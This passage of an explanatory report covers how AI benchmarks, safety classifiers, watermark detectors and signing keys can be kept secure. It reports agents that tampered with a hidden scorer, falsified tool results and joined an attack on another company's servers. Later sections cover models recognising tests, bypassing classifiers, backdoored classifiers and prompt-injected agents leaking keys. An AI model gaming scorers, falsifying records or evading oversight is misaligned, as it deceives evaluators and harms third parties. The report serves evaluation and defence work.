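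The agents could probably have stopped there, because OpenAI was not running the judge and METR believes they would have passed by submitting the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and expected the judge to disqualify them. They spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked, interfere with it, or change the records they thought it would read. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were looking mainly for information about the scorer and were much less interested in answers.

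This is evidence against relying on a secret scorer. The agents did not know how OpenAI had set up the scoring, which gave them a reason to look for that information, even on another company's computers. However, their mistaken belief in the judge may have kept some of them from submitting false flags. If OpenAI had told them that it checked only flags, they might not have attacked, but they could have cheated on every task. A better scorer would still work after agents read a full description of it.

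METR also points to causes other than secrecy. It says the benchmark's authors estimate that about 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to attack with the intended flaw, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a cheat. Some agents could also run for many days, alongside thousands of others. Nobody repeated the experiment with a published scorer or with only solvable tasks, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and they caught it making mistakes.

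The benchmark includes impossible tasks partly because Wang, Schiller and colleagues do not have a working attack for every task, as these are extremely difficult to write. They point out that this leaves fewer complete solutions for models to memorise, but it also means that nobody can be sure which tasks are solvable. Across all their experiments, agents solved 239 different tasks.

A tester could give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but someone would first have to establish which tasks are impossible. The credit might also encourage agents to give up too easily. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already tended to stop early after deciding that a flaw was unusable.

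A judge that reads transcripts also needs records that the agent cannot alter. METR found falsified tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the cases it saw were small tests. The agreement on 58 runs does not show how well the judges would do against agents that falsify their records.

Readers of published scores cannot tell from a benchmark's name which scorer the developer used. For example, counting GPT-5.5's flags without the judge would raise its result from 120 to 210, an increase of 75%. A developer that leaves out part of a published scorer should report the omission, even if it keeps other details private.

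### Keeping answers away from models

The most direct remedy is to keep the answers and the scorer on a separate server that the agent cannot reach. The public harness sends the agent's final submission to the server and gets a score back. If BrowseComp had worked this way, its public code would not have needed a key. However, somebody has to pay for the server and secure it for as long as people use the test, and users have to trust a score they cannot calculate themselves.

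Scores also reveal information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the server returns the number of correct answers. A developer can submit one set of guesses, change a single answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, one more submission shows which of the other two options is right. The developer can therefore learn all 100 answers in at most 201 submissions. The server can limit how often each developer submits or return only rounded scores, but both measures make the test less useful to honest developers.

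A separate server hides the answers but not the questions, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can record whatever the tester sends. Some arrangements keep the questions from the company and the model's weights from the tester, but they need special hardware or a third party that both sides trust.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems with puzzles that people find easy, keeps several sets of puzzles so that it can publish one without giving away the others. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set stays off the web, but ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models, so the puzzles pass through other companies' servers. It reserves the private set for competition entries that run without internet access. Each step protects the puzzles better but limits which models ARC Prize can test, because it cannot use the private set on a model that is available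 only through a company's servers.

Held-out sets also get less criticism. If GraphWalks had been private, Anthropic could not have found the wrong answers in it, and OpenAI might not have noticed them. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the items and giving named reviewers access to the rest. Anyone who finds a high error rate in the public sample has good reason to distrust the private items too.

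A canary string takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if developers remove the marked files from their training data, and it fails if someone copies a question into an article without the string. The string can also serve as a check on training data. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the data must have contained it. That does not prove that the data included the answers, because people also quote canary strings when they write about them. A canary string also does not stop a model from looking up answers during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

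Replacing test items periodically limits how long a leak can do damage, but many candidate replacements may be unusable. For the part of ExploitGym based on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Wang, Schiller and colleagues started with 403 candidate flaws and kept 185 after checks. To keep scores comparable, the tester can run several models on both the old and the new set. If the models average 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, the new set is about eight points harder for them, provided they had not seen the old answers. Models that finished training before the old set became public are the safest choice.

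### Committing to a hidden set

When a tester keeps a test set private, outsiders cannot tell whether she changes it after seeing the results, for example by dropping questions that a favoured model got wrong. To let them check, she can publish a hash of the file before testing begins. When she retires the set, she publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the two values. A match shows that she has not changed the set.

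Short answers need extra protection. Suppose the tester publishes a separate SHA-256 hash for each answer to a multiple-choice test. The hashes of A, B, C and D begin 559aead0, df7e70e5, 6b23c0d5 and 3f39d5c3. Anyone who sees a hash beginning df7e70e5 can hash each of the four letters and learn that the answer is B. The hash function works correctly, but there are only four possibilities to try. An answer that is a year between 1900 and 2026 is hardly safer, with 127 possibilities.

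Hashing the whole answer file at once can still expose the answers. A test of 100 questions with four options each allows 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, but an attacker with a good model may already have 95 correct answers. Even if he doesn't know which five are wrong, he has only about 18 billion combinations to try, and an ordinary computer can do that within hours.

The solution is to add a random value before hashing, as the company in the permission-gate example did with its rule file. With 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values to try for each guess at the answer. The tester keeps the random value secret until she publishes the answer. If she hashes the answers separately, each needs its own random value, because publishing one answer with a shared value would let people guess the rest. Separate values also let her retire a few questions at a time and prove that she hasn't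 altered them.

The hash does not prove that the questions were fair, that the answers were right, or that nobody leaked them. The tester could also commit to ten different sets and later reveal only the one that gave the result she wanted. She should label each hash with the test it belongs to and put it in a transparency log, where outsiders can count her commitments and ask about any set she never revealed.

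### Measuring a leak

A held-out set can also help a tester find out whether the public set has leaked. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 public items right but only 70% of 100 held-out items. The gap might mean that the model has seen the public answers, but it might also be partly luck, because another sample of questions would have given somewhat different scores.

To estimate the role of luck, the tester calculates the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples:

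√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = √(0.00032 + 0.0021) ≈ 0.049

The standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9.6 points, so the interval for the true gap runs from about 0.4 to 19.6 points. This is just enough to suggest a real difference, which could be trivial or very large.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set. Increasing the public set from 500 items to 5,000 would narrow the interval only slightly, to between about 1 and 19 points, while increasing the held-out set from 100 items to 400 would narrow it to between 4.3 and 15.7. Testers who want to detect leaks should therefore hold back more items than they might think necessary, even though outsiders will have fewer to examine.

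A real gap does not prove a leak either, because the held-out items may be harder. To prevent this, the tester can write all the items first and divide them at random. She can also test an older model that finished training before the public set appeared. If it shows the same gap, leaked answers are probably not the cause. She should also expect false alarms when she compares many models. Among 20 models with no leak, about one will have an interval that excludes zero by chance.

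Comparing scores on two sets of questions cannot detect small leaks. The correction to each BrowseComp score was 0.24 points, or three questions out of 1,266. Detecting a gap that small would take two equal sets of well over 100,000 questions each. Anthropic found its cases by examining transcripts, which works for leaks of any size but only when the transcripts show where the model got its answers.

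### Petri and tests without an answer key

Tests of a model's behaviour often have no correct answers to hide. Publishing such a test mainly makes it easier for models to recognise it, or for developers to train models to behave well in its particular scenarios. Petri, the testing tool mentioned earlier, runs tests of this kind. An AI auditor follows a written instruction called a seed, plays the user and simulates the tested model's surroundings. An AI judge then scores the conversation for traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) announced the tool's release on 6 October 2025, with results from 111 seeds on 14 models. The models' misbehaviour included deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping with harmful requests.

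The seeds are public, but the auditor writes a new conversation each time, so a model cannot simply memorise the right replies. It can still notice that a situation looks artificial. The Decoder reported that Anthropic acknowledged this problem and described the first scores as preliminary, because they depended on how capable the auditor and judge were.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added two measures to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the model sees it, and the auditor rewrites any message flagged as unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds to include more background and fewer obvious temptations. It then counted how often ten models stated that they were in a test. For Claude models, the two measures together reduced that rate by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and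 the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

Anthropic measured only the suspicions that models stated, and it did not yet have concrete evidence of how much its changes reduced unstated ones. As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the conversations and found that some models had apparently missed the temptations, which now came later and were less obvious. A lower misbehaviour score can therefore mean that the model didn't notice its chance to misbehave.

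Writing new scenarios takes less work here than writing new exam questions. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and Anthropic invited outsiders to contribute more. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates scenarios for one behaviour chosen by a researcher, then measures how often and how severely that behaviour occurs. The paper reports results for four behaviours on 16 models, and finds that Bloom can reliably tell ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave. Developers can still train a model to avoid a behaviour that they know Bloom will measure. That is a good outcome if the improvement carries over to real use, but the score is misleading if the model has only learned what Bloom's scenarios look like.

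Petri's third version works with Bloom and has an add-on called Dish, which can run the tests with the model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the real software it runs in. This should make the tests much harder for the model to recognise. It also gives the developer an advantage over outsiders, who can use the same published tool but may not have the real prompt or software and would then have to use a less realistic imitation.

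Anthropic released this version as it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the transfer on 8 May 2026. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. The UK AI Security Institute had already made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

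Anthropic's results show why ownership of the tool matters. In January 2026 it reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were the strongest models it tested and did about equally well. Anthropic took some care to avoid bias, using auditors from two companies and judges from three. But it also wrote the scenarios and chose which traits to score, and a rival could reasonably suspect that those choices favoured Claude.

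Meridian Labs now decides what goes into future versions, so it can add a scenario or correct the scoring even if Claude then does worse. Anyone could already copy the public code and change it, but rival companies are more likely to accept a shared version from a nonprofit than from a competitor. How independent Meridian Labs is in practice will depend on who funds it and who writes most of the new scenarios.

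The transfer does not change who runs the tests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders still rely on Anthropic's account of which version it ran and what it found. Anthropic also knows every scenario it wrote before the transfer. An independent steward could write new scenarios, keep some of them private and use them to test every company's models. No AI company could do this convincingly, because its rivals would suspect it of training its own models on the private scenarios.

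## Publishing safety classifiers and watermark detectors

Unlike evaluation tools, which testers run when they choose, safety classifiers and watermark detectors continuously process messages and files from strangers, some of whom want to fool them. If a developer publishes such a tool, those people can practise on their own copy. A published classifier offers less protection but remains useful. Publishing the usual kind of text-watermark detector does more harm, because it contains shared secret keys that would also let people forge the watermark.

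### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

To build most safety classifiers, developers collect thousands of messages, label each one as allowed or forbidden under a policy, and train a model to predict the labels. The model isn't given the policy itself, so if the policy changes, the developers have to train it again.

Each time OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content, it reads the developer's written policy alongside that content and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to label posts about cheating. Its moderators might write that players may discuss how the game catches cheats but may not say where to download cheating software. They can change the rule by editing that sentence, and the new version applies to the next post.

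The developer can also read the model's reasoning, which helps to find ambiguous sentences in the policy, but the reasoning is not a reliable record of why the model made its decision. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two versions of its safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. It also published a technical report and worked on documentation with ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools. It did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal tool for which it had developed the method. It also kept private the small, fast classifiers that pick out content for Safety Reasoner to review, and the detailed policies it applies in its own products.

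OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open implementation of the approach used in its private model, Safety Reasoner, and the two score differently on the same tests. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) therefore overstates what was released by describing it as access to a moderation model that important products currently use. A researcher who finds a fault in the public model has reason to suspect the same fault in the private one, but can't confirm it from the public weights.

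### How accurate it is

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, Safety Reasoner, and the gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from.

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
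| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column look poor because the test is strict: OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied them all correctly. The technical report does not give the number of policies. If there were ten and errors were independent, a model that applied each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right on about 46% of items. The column is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how often a classifier would misapply a single policy.

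The other two columns come from public test sets. An F1 score combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose 100 messages in a set are harmful. If the model catches 83 of them and wrongly flags 17 harmless ones, both shares are 83%, and so is the F1 score. On these sets the smaller safeguard model does about as well as the larger one, which helps developers who cannot afford to run the larger one.

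OpenAI names two limitations of the safeguard models. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than they do, especially on complex risks. The models also take a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run them on everything people post. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power.

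None of these tests measures how well the classifier holds up against someone who has studied its weights. The closest evidence comes from a test in which the system message forbids a phrase and the user tries to make the model write it. The larger safeguard model resisted 80.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The smaller one resisted 64.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for its gpt-oss counterpart. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the safeguard models, and says that more research is needed to explain the decline. But a classifier also has to follow its instructions while reading text from strangers, so the decline could matter there too.

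### The dispute over open classifiers

Access to a classifier's weights makes it easier to find content it misjudges. A week after the release, *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) presented the views of four researchers, who disagree mainly about how much this matters.

David Krueger, who teaches AI safety at the research institute Mila, said that the release of gpt-oss-safeguard can help attackers as well as defenders. He thinks it will make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. If he is right, companies that never chose to use gpt-oss-safeguard are also at risk. Nolan notes that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

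Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing how defences work may cause some harm in the short term, but he expected it to eventually produce defences that are hard to get around. He also thought that OpenAI probably considers the risk to its own models low because it has other safeguards.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it makes sense to give developers tools that work against everyone else. He said he and his colleagues had recently stumbled on a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

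John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had a different worry, which Nolan quotes from the news site VentureBeat. He said that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that wrote it, so if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's, one company's view of safety could become the norm and cut short wider investigation of what different sectors need.

An experiment could largely settle the disagreement between Krueger and Trager. Two equally skilled teams would attack the same live service for the same number of hours, but only one would have the classifier's weights. If both teams succeeded about equally often, publishing the weights would have given attackers little help. The result could change over time, though. Trager's argument depends on closed safeguards being weak, and his 95% figure describes them in 2025. As these safeguards improve, attackers gain more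 from seeing inside them.

His argument also depends on who sends harmful requests. A company could check its logs to see how many of these people give up after one refusal. If most do, even a filter that experts can beat prevents a lot of harm.

Mavroudis's prediction will hold only if people find faults, developers fix them, and users install the fixed version. All three can be counted. The last is the most doubtful, because downloaded weights do not update automatically.

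gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy a developer writes, which partly addresses Thickstun's concern. But the model may still interpret vague words such as "harassment" as it was trained to. A tester could check this by writing policies that contradict OpenAI's own and seeing whether the model follows them. It would also help to know how many developers write their own policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. These save developers work, but if most developers use them unchanged, OpenAI's view of what suits a teenager will spread as Thickstun feared.

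On present evidence, publishing this classifier seems reasonable. It gives small companies a tool they could not easily build, and OpenAI's own products do not depend on it alone. The case for publishing would be weaker for a company whose only protection was the model it published.

### What can stay private when the weights are open

A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep several things from attackers even though they have the same weights.

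The policy text is one thing a company can keep private when it releases a safety classifier. An attacker who practises on his own copy of the classifier then has to guess the policy, and his results depend on how accurate his guess is. Most services publish general rules for their users, so he won't be far off, but the company can still withhold its detailed definitions and borderline examples.

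The company can also keep its thresholds private. The model classifies each message, and the company decides whether to block it, warn the user or ask a person to review it. If a classifier that uses less compute screens messages first, the company also sets the score that triggers a full review. People can discover these thresholds by probing, as with the payment limit in the permission-gate example, so keeping them private only delays their discovery.

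Signals about the account are harder for an attacker to learn in advance. A company can consider how old an account is, whether it has broken the rules before, and how many of its messages the filter has refused in the past hour. Unlike practice at home, each failed attempt on the live service adds to the account's record, which makes probing harder.

Other layers of protection can stay private too. Suppose an attacker writes messages that get past his own copy of the classifier, and half of them also get past the live one. If another layer stops 90% of that half, 5% of his messages get through. This works only if the two layers make different mistakes. A second filter built from the same public weights may let through much of what the first one missed, so a company that uses a public model should not base its other layers on it.

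Because of all this private material, a researcher who has the weights still needs access to the service to find out what it blocks.

### SynthID Text's keys and scores

A company can publish a classifier model and keep its settings private. Similarly, it can publish the program for SynthID Text, Google's text watermarking tool, without the keys. Google released the program as open source in October 2024. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reported that Google also built it into its Gemini app and website to mark and identify text.

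A language model writes by giving each possible next word (strictly, each token) a probability and then picking one. After "The weather today is", the candidates might include "cold", "chilly" and "mild". SynthID Text combines its secret keys with the last few words to calculate a score for each candidate. In a simplified version with one key, each score is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If "chilly" scores 1 and the other two score 0, the program makes the model somewhat more likely to pick "chilly". After a different phrase, "chilly" might score 0, so the model does not overuse any particular word and readers notice nothing.

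The detector uses the same keys to recalculate the score of each word in a text, and the simplest detector then averages those scores. A person who has never seen the keys picks high-scoring words about half the time, so her text should average about 0.50, while marked text should average higher.

Suppose a text of 200 words averages 0.60. A single score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of 200 such scores has a standard deviation of

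0.5 / √200 ≈ 0.035

The result is 0.10 above chance, or about 2.8 standard deviations. Between two and three in a thousand unmarked texts would score this high, so a teacher who checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves could expect two or three false alarms. The same average is stronger evidence in a longer text. At 800 words, it would be 5.7 standard deviations above chance, which would almost never happen by luck. At 50 words, it would be only 1.4 above, and about one in ten unmarked texts would score that high.

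Editing weakens the mark. For *SynthID*, Google recommends calculating each score from a run of five tokens. A longer run makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to damage. In the simplified version, changing one word can affect its own score and those of the next four words. Ten scattered changes in the 200-word text could return 50 scores to chance. The average would fall to 0.575, only 2.1 standard deviations above chance, and about one unmarked text in fifty would score as high. Google says that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The mark is also weaker in factual answers, because the model has little choice of words when, for example, it names the capital of France.

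In practice, SynthID Text uses a list of keys, each adding a layer of scores. Google also supplies a trained detector that can replace the simple average. It classifies text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and its operator sets two thresholds to control the rates of false positives and false negatives.

### Why the keys also allow forgery

Anyone who can calculate the scores can write text that scores well. A forger with the keys can look up which of several synonyms scores 1 in a given position and use that one. If she does this often enough, the detector will wrongly attribute her text to the model. She could discredit a genuine witness statement by circulating a slightly reworded copy that tests as machine-written. Google warns developers to store each configuration securely and privately, because otherwise others may be able to copy the watermark trivially.

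Models that tokenize text the same way can share one set of keys and one detector, so users have fewer detectors to consult. But each company that shares the keys can forge the others' mark, and a leak at one company affects them all.

Changing the keys after a leak protects only new text. Text marked with the old keys still has to be checked with the old detector, which can no longer tell it from forgeries. A provider that changes its keys regularly limits the damage, because a stolen set casts doubt on only a few months of text.

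### Three ways to offer a detector

Google describes three options for a developer that has trained a detector.

| Option | Who can check a text | What a forger gains | What outsiders take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only the developer | Nothing | Whatever the developer reports |
| Semi-private (behind an interface) | Anyone the developer admits | A way to test forgeries and altered copies | That the answers come from a working detector |
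| Public | Anyone, on their own computer | The keys | Little about the detector, but a positive result no longer proves where a text came from |

Google advises developers to choose according to the infrastructure and processes they can support. The effect on forgery seems more important. A downloadable detector must include the keys because it needs them to calculate the scores. It can still be useful where nobody has much reason to forge the mark, for instance to keep machine-written text out of a model's training data. A company offering a detector for that purpose should give it separate keys.

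For most other purposes, the semi-private option is the best of the three. Google offers image detection this way, through its Gemini chatbot. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how a picture of US senator Mitch McConnell was identified as fake by its watermark in 2026, even though it had spread as screenshots. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images in May 2026.

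Users of such a service depend on the provider to run it properly. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) reports that fact-checkers who checked a video with Gemini first got a positive result for the watermark, then negative results in later chats. In further tests, Gemini apparently kept repeating its result for the first file in a chat, even after they uploaded another. Google told them on 16 July 2026 that it had resolved the problem. The watermark itself may have worked throughout, but users could not see that the result was for a different file.

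Outsiders can catch some errors without seeing the detector. A newspaper could submit 1,000 of its own articles published before language models existed. If the detector flagged none of them, the newspaper could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for such articles was below about 0.3%. It could also measure how often the detector misses watermarks by submitting text it had generated with the provider's model. Neither check would show how the detector handles a skilled forgery.

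An interface also lets attackers submit altered files until they get the answer they want. The provider can limit requests, but fact-checkers often need to make many too.

Keeping the detector private does not protect the mark from people who study marked files. In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images and shown how to remove the mark from generated images or add it to other pictures. Weatherbed reports in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that Google says this is untrue, and her own verdict is "Kind of, but not really." An independent tester could check the forgery claim by asking the developer to add the mark to photographs the tester had just taken, then submitting them to Google's detector. SynthID marks images and text by different methods, so the claim reveals little about the security of SynthID Text.

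### Watermarks that anyone can check

A provider could safely publish the detector for a watermark that carries a digital signature, because the detector needs only the public key. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a watermark for sound recordings in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*. The publisher signs a short message, such as its name and the date, and the program hides the message and signature in the sound itself. Anyone with the public key can extract and check them offline. Signed records attached to a file, such as C2PA content credentials, also allow public checking, but websites can strip them out.

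After 1,905 ten-second clips of watermarked speech were compressed, cropped, filtered or converted to another format, between 98.3% and 99.8% still passed the watermark check, depending on the treatment. The detector accepted none of the 3,810 unsigned recordings and made no mistakes in 30,480 checks with the wrong key.

This security requires a watermark that holds more data. The signature is 64 bytes (512 bits). With a 49-byte message and the extra data needed to correct errors, the program has to hide 1,160 bits, while the neural audio watermarks used for comparison carry 16 to 40. Yang and colleagues' watermark therefore needs at least 4.09 seconds of sound, and listeners may notice it more. It scored 3.82 on a standard measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6, compared with a reported score of about 4.47 for AudioSeal, one of the neural watermarks.

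A publicly checkable mark is also easier to destroy on purpose, because everyone, including people who want to damage it, must know where in the recording it sits. The signature must also be recovered exactly. Error correction can repair up to 15 damaged bytes out of 145, and beyond that the check fails. The average in SynthID Text, by contrast, declines gradually as people edit the text, so a damaged mark may still count as evidence. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker can always erase their mark with some loss of sound quality, and claim only that the attacker cannot forge a signed message.

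The basic signature covers the hidden message but not the recording, so someone could move a genuine watermark into a different recording. An optional mode also ties the signature to features of the sound, and in tests it rejected every watermark moved this way.

Text has much less room for a signature. Even if every word could carry one bit, a signature of this size would need 512 words, and changing a few of them could break it. Real sentences carry less, because often only one word makes sense in a given position. A publicly checkable watermark may therefore suit long documents that people share unchanged, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot's short replies.

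A provider could put both a public and a private watermark on the same recording. The public one would resist forgery, and the private one might survive if somebody removed the public one. Yang and colleagues found that their watermark works alongside AudioSeal. Users would then need a rule for conflicting results. The sensible rule is to treat a missing public watermark as a missing signature, not as evidence that a person made the recording.

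### Legal duties to offer detection

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, marking content without making the means of detection available does not comply. For systems within the law's scope, this effectively rules out Google's option of keeping the detector fully private. The guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages that only machines read from these requirements.

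The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code that independent experts drew up for the Commission, lets providers offer detection as a public specification, as software or as an online service. A provider can therefore comply without giving anyone its watermark keys. Detection must be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their costs are substantial. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free access, with no limit on the number of requests.

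Detectors for plain text are an exception. Providers may restrict them to verified experts because they are less reliable and could mislead the public, as the two or three false alarms in the teacher's 1,000 essays show. The restriction is meant to last only until more reliable methods exist. In the meantime, someone who wonders whether a chatbot wrote a product review may have no official way to check.

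Under the code, a service must also delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it. On request, it must provide a signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. In a case like the one at Lead Stories, someone could use the hash to find out that a result belonged to another file, but not to detect a wrong result for the right file. If a company closes its detector without replacing it, it must make the detector available to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

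The code requires providers to keep the private keys for signed file records confidential, except where circumstances make that impossible, such as when the system runs on the user's own computer. This leaves a gap for open models, because users can extract the key from their own machines and sign whatever they like.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must make this easier. They can adopt a standard way to send requests to the right detector, run a shared detector, or add a public signpost that tells software which detector to use. A signpost needs no secret because it doesn't check the picture itself.

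Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the law, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says they may face closer scrutiny. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

California's AI Transparency Act covers less content but is more specific about the tool. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are available to the public in the state. They must offer a free public tool that shows whether their own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, but not text. Users must be able to upload a file or give a link, and software must be able to use the tool without going through the company's website. A provider may limit access to address demonstrable security risks, so it doesn't have to publish the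 detector or its keys. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026.

A negative result under either law shows only that the provider's detector found no mark. The content may have come from another company's system, or someone may have removed the mark. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the European code leaves it unclear who is liable when someone removes the mark from a fake and spreads it.

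The European code also leaves most testing to the providers. They measure their own error rates, using internal tests until recognised public ones exist, and can choose whether to invite independent experts. The authorities can ask for a provider's documentation and access to its detector, but members of the public can only submit files and see the results.

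## Holding, sharing and revoking signing keys

A company has to keep a safety tool's signing key secret from the public, but it can let an outside body hold the key, or share it among several parties so that none of them can sign alone. This choice determines who can secretly change the tool's rules. Signatures protect users only if somebody checks them and checks whether the key has been revoked, and software often does neither.

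### What the keys sign

Developers of safety tools use signing keys for four main purposes.

| What the key signs | What a thief could do | Why the harm is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases | Pass off a scanner or filter containing malware as the official version | The malware may already have stolen users' passwords |
| Model files | Replace a safety classifier with one that ignores certain content | Users may not notice, because the altered model works normally most of the time |
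| Enforcement decisions | Approve a payment or other action that the rules forbid | The money may be gone |
| Records of where a picture or recording came from | Make a fabricated picture pass as a photograph | Copies keep circulating, and people start to doubt genuine pictures signed with the same key |

Altered model files are especially hard to spot because a model's weights are a very long list of numbers, which a reviewer can't read the way they can read a program. Google warns that an attacker could add a behaviour that appears only for particular inputs. A classifier altered this way could pass every ordinary test and still let through any message that contains a phrase the attacker chose.

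A company should use a separate key for each purpose. If the same key signs releases and payment approvals, someone who breaks into the release server can approve payments too.

### Keys that software cannot copy

Many programs keep their signing key in a file or in memory, where other software on the same machine may be able to read it. Hardware key storage prevents this by generating the key inside a separate chip or device, which signs the data the computer sends it. The key never leaves the device, so a thief would have to steal the device or break its protection. Researchers have broken the protection on some processors' attestation keys.

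*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines what hardware key storage achieves when an AI agent does the signing. It mentions an agent framework that leaked its private keys in under five minutes after an attacker planted instructions in an email. Hardware storage would have prevented the leak, but the instructions might still have led the agent to request a signature, and the device signs any request that arrives through a valid session.

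To prevent this, their system lets the operator register the hash of the approved document before the agent reads anything from outside. The system then refuses to sign any other document. If the document doesn't exist yet, for example because the agent still has to write it, a person must approve the signature. In tests on three models that tended to follow planted instructions, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without these protections and never with all of them.

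One of the protections was an AI judge that compared each request with what the user originally asked for. A plausible file name fooled it in all 60 trials that tested this. Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on the hash or on a person's approval, and treat the judge as an extra filter.

If a server signs releases with a hardware key, an intruder can use the key while controlling the server but can't copy it. After shutting the intruder out, the developer still has to find everything the intruder signed, so the device that holds the key should record each signature in a log that the server's software cannot alter.

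### An offline root and keys that expire

A developer that signs something every day can't keep its only key in a safe. The usual solution is two levels of keys. A root key, stored on a device with no network connection, signs certificates for the working keys, and each certificate expires after a fixed period. Users' software has only the root's public key built in as its trust anchor.

Expiry limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If certificates last 30 days and a thief takes a working key at a random moment, he can use it for 15 days on average, compared with two and a half years if they last five years. But with 30-day certificates, someone has to get the root key out of the safe every month, which takes time and briefly exposes the key.

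Replacing keys on a schedule, known as rotation, also prepares the team for an emergency. A team that has never replaced a key may find out during a break-in that a forgotten script still depends on the old one. After a known theft, the team should revoke at the same time every credential the intruder could have reached, because the intruder could use any that still works to steal the replacements.

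Replacing the root is harder because it is the trust anchor. The old root can sign a statement naming the new one, and users' software can accept the change automatically. But this isn't safe if somebody has stolen the old root's key, since the thief could name their own root. A developer can prepare for this by building a second root into the software from the start and storing its key somewhere else.

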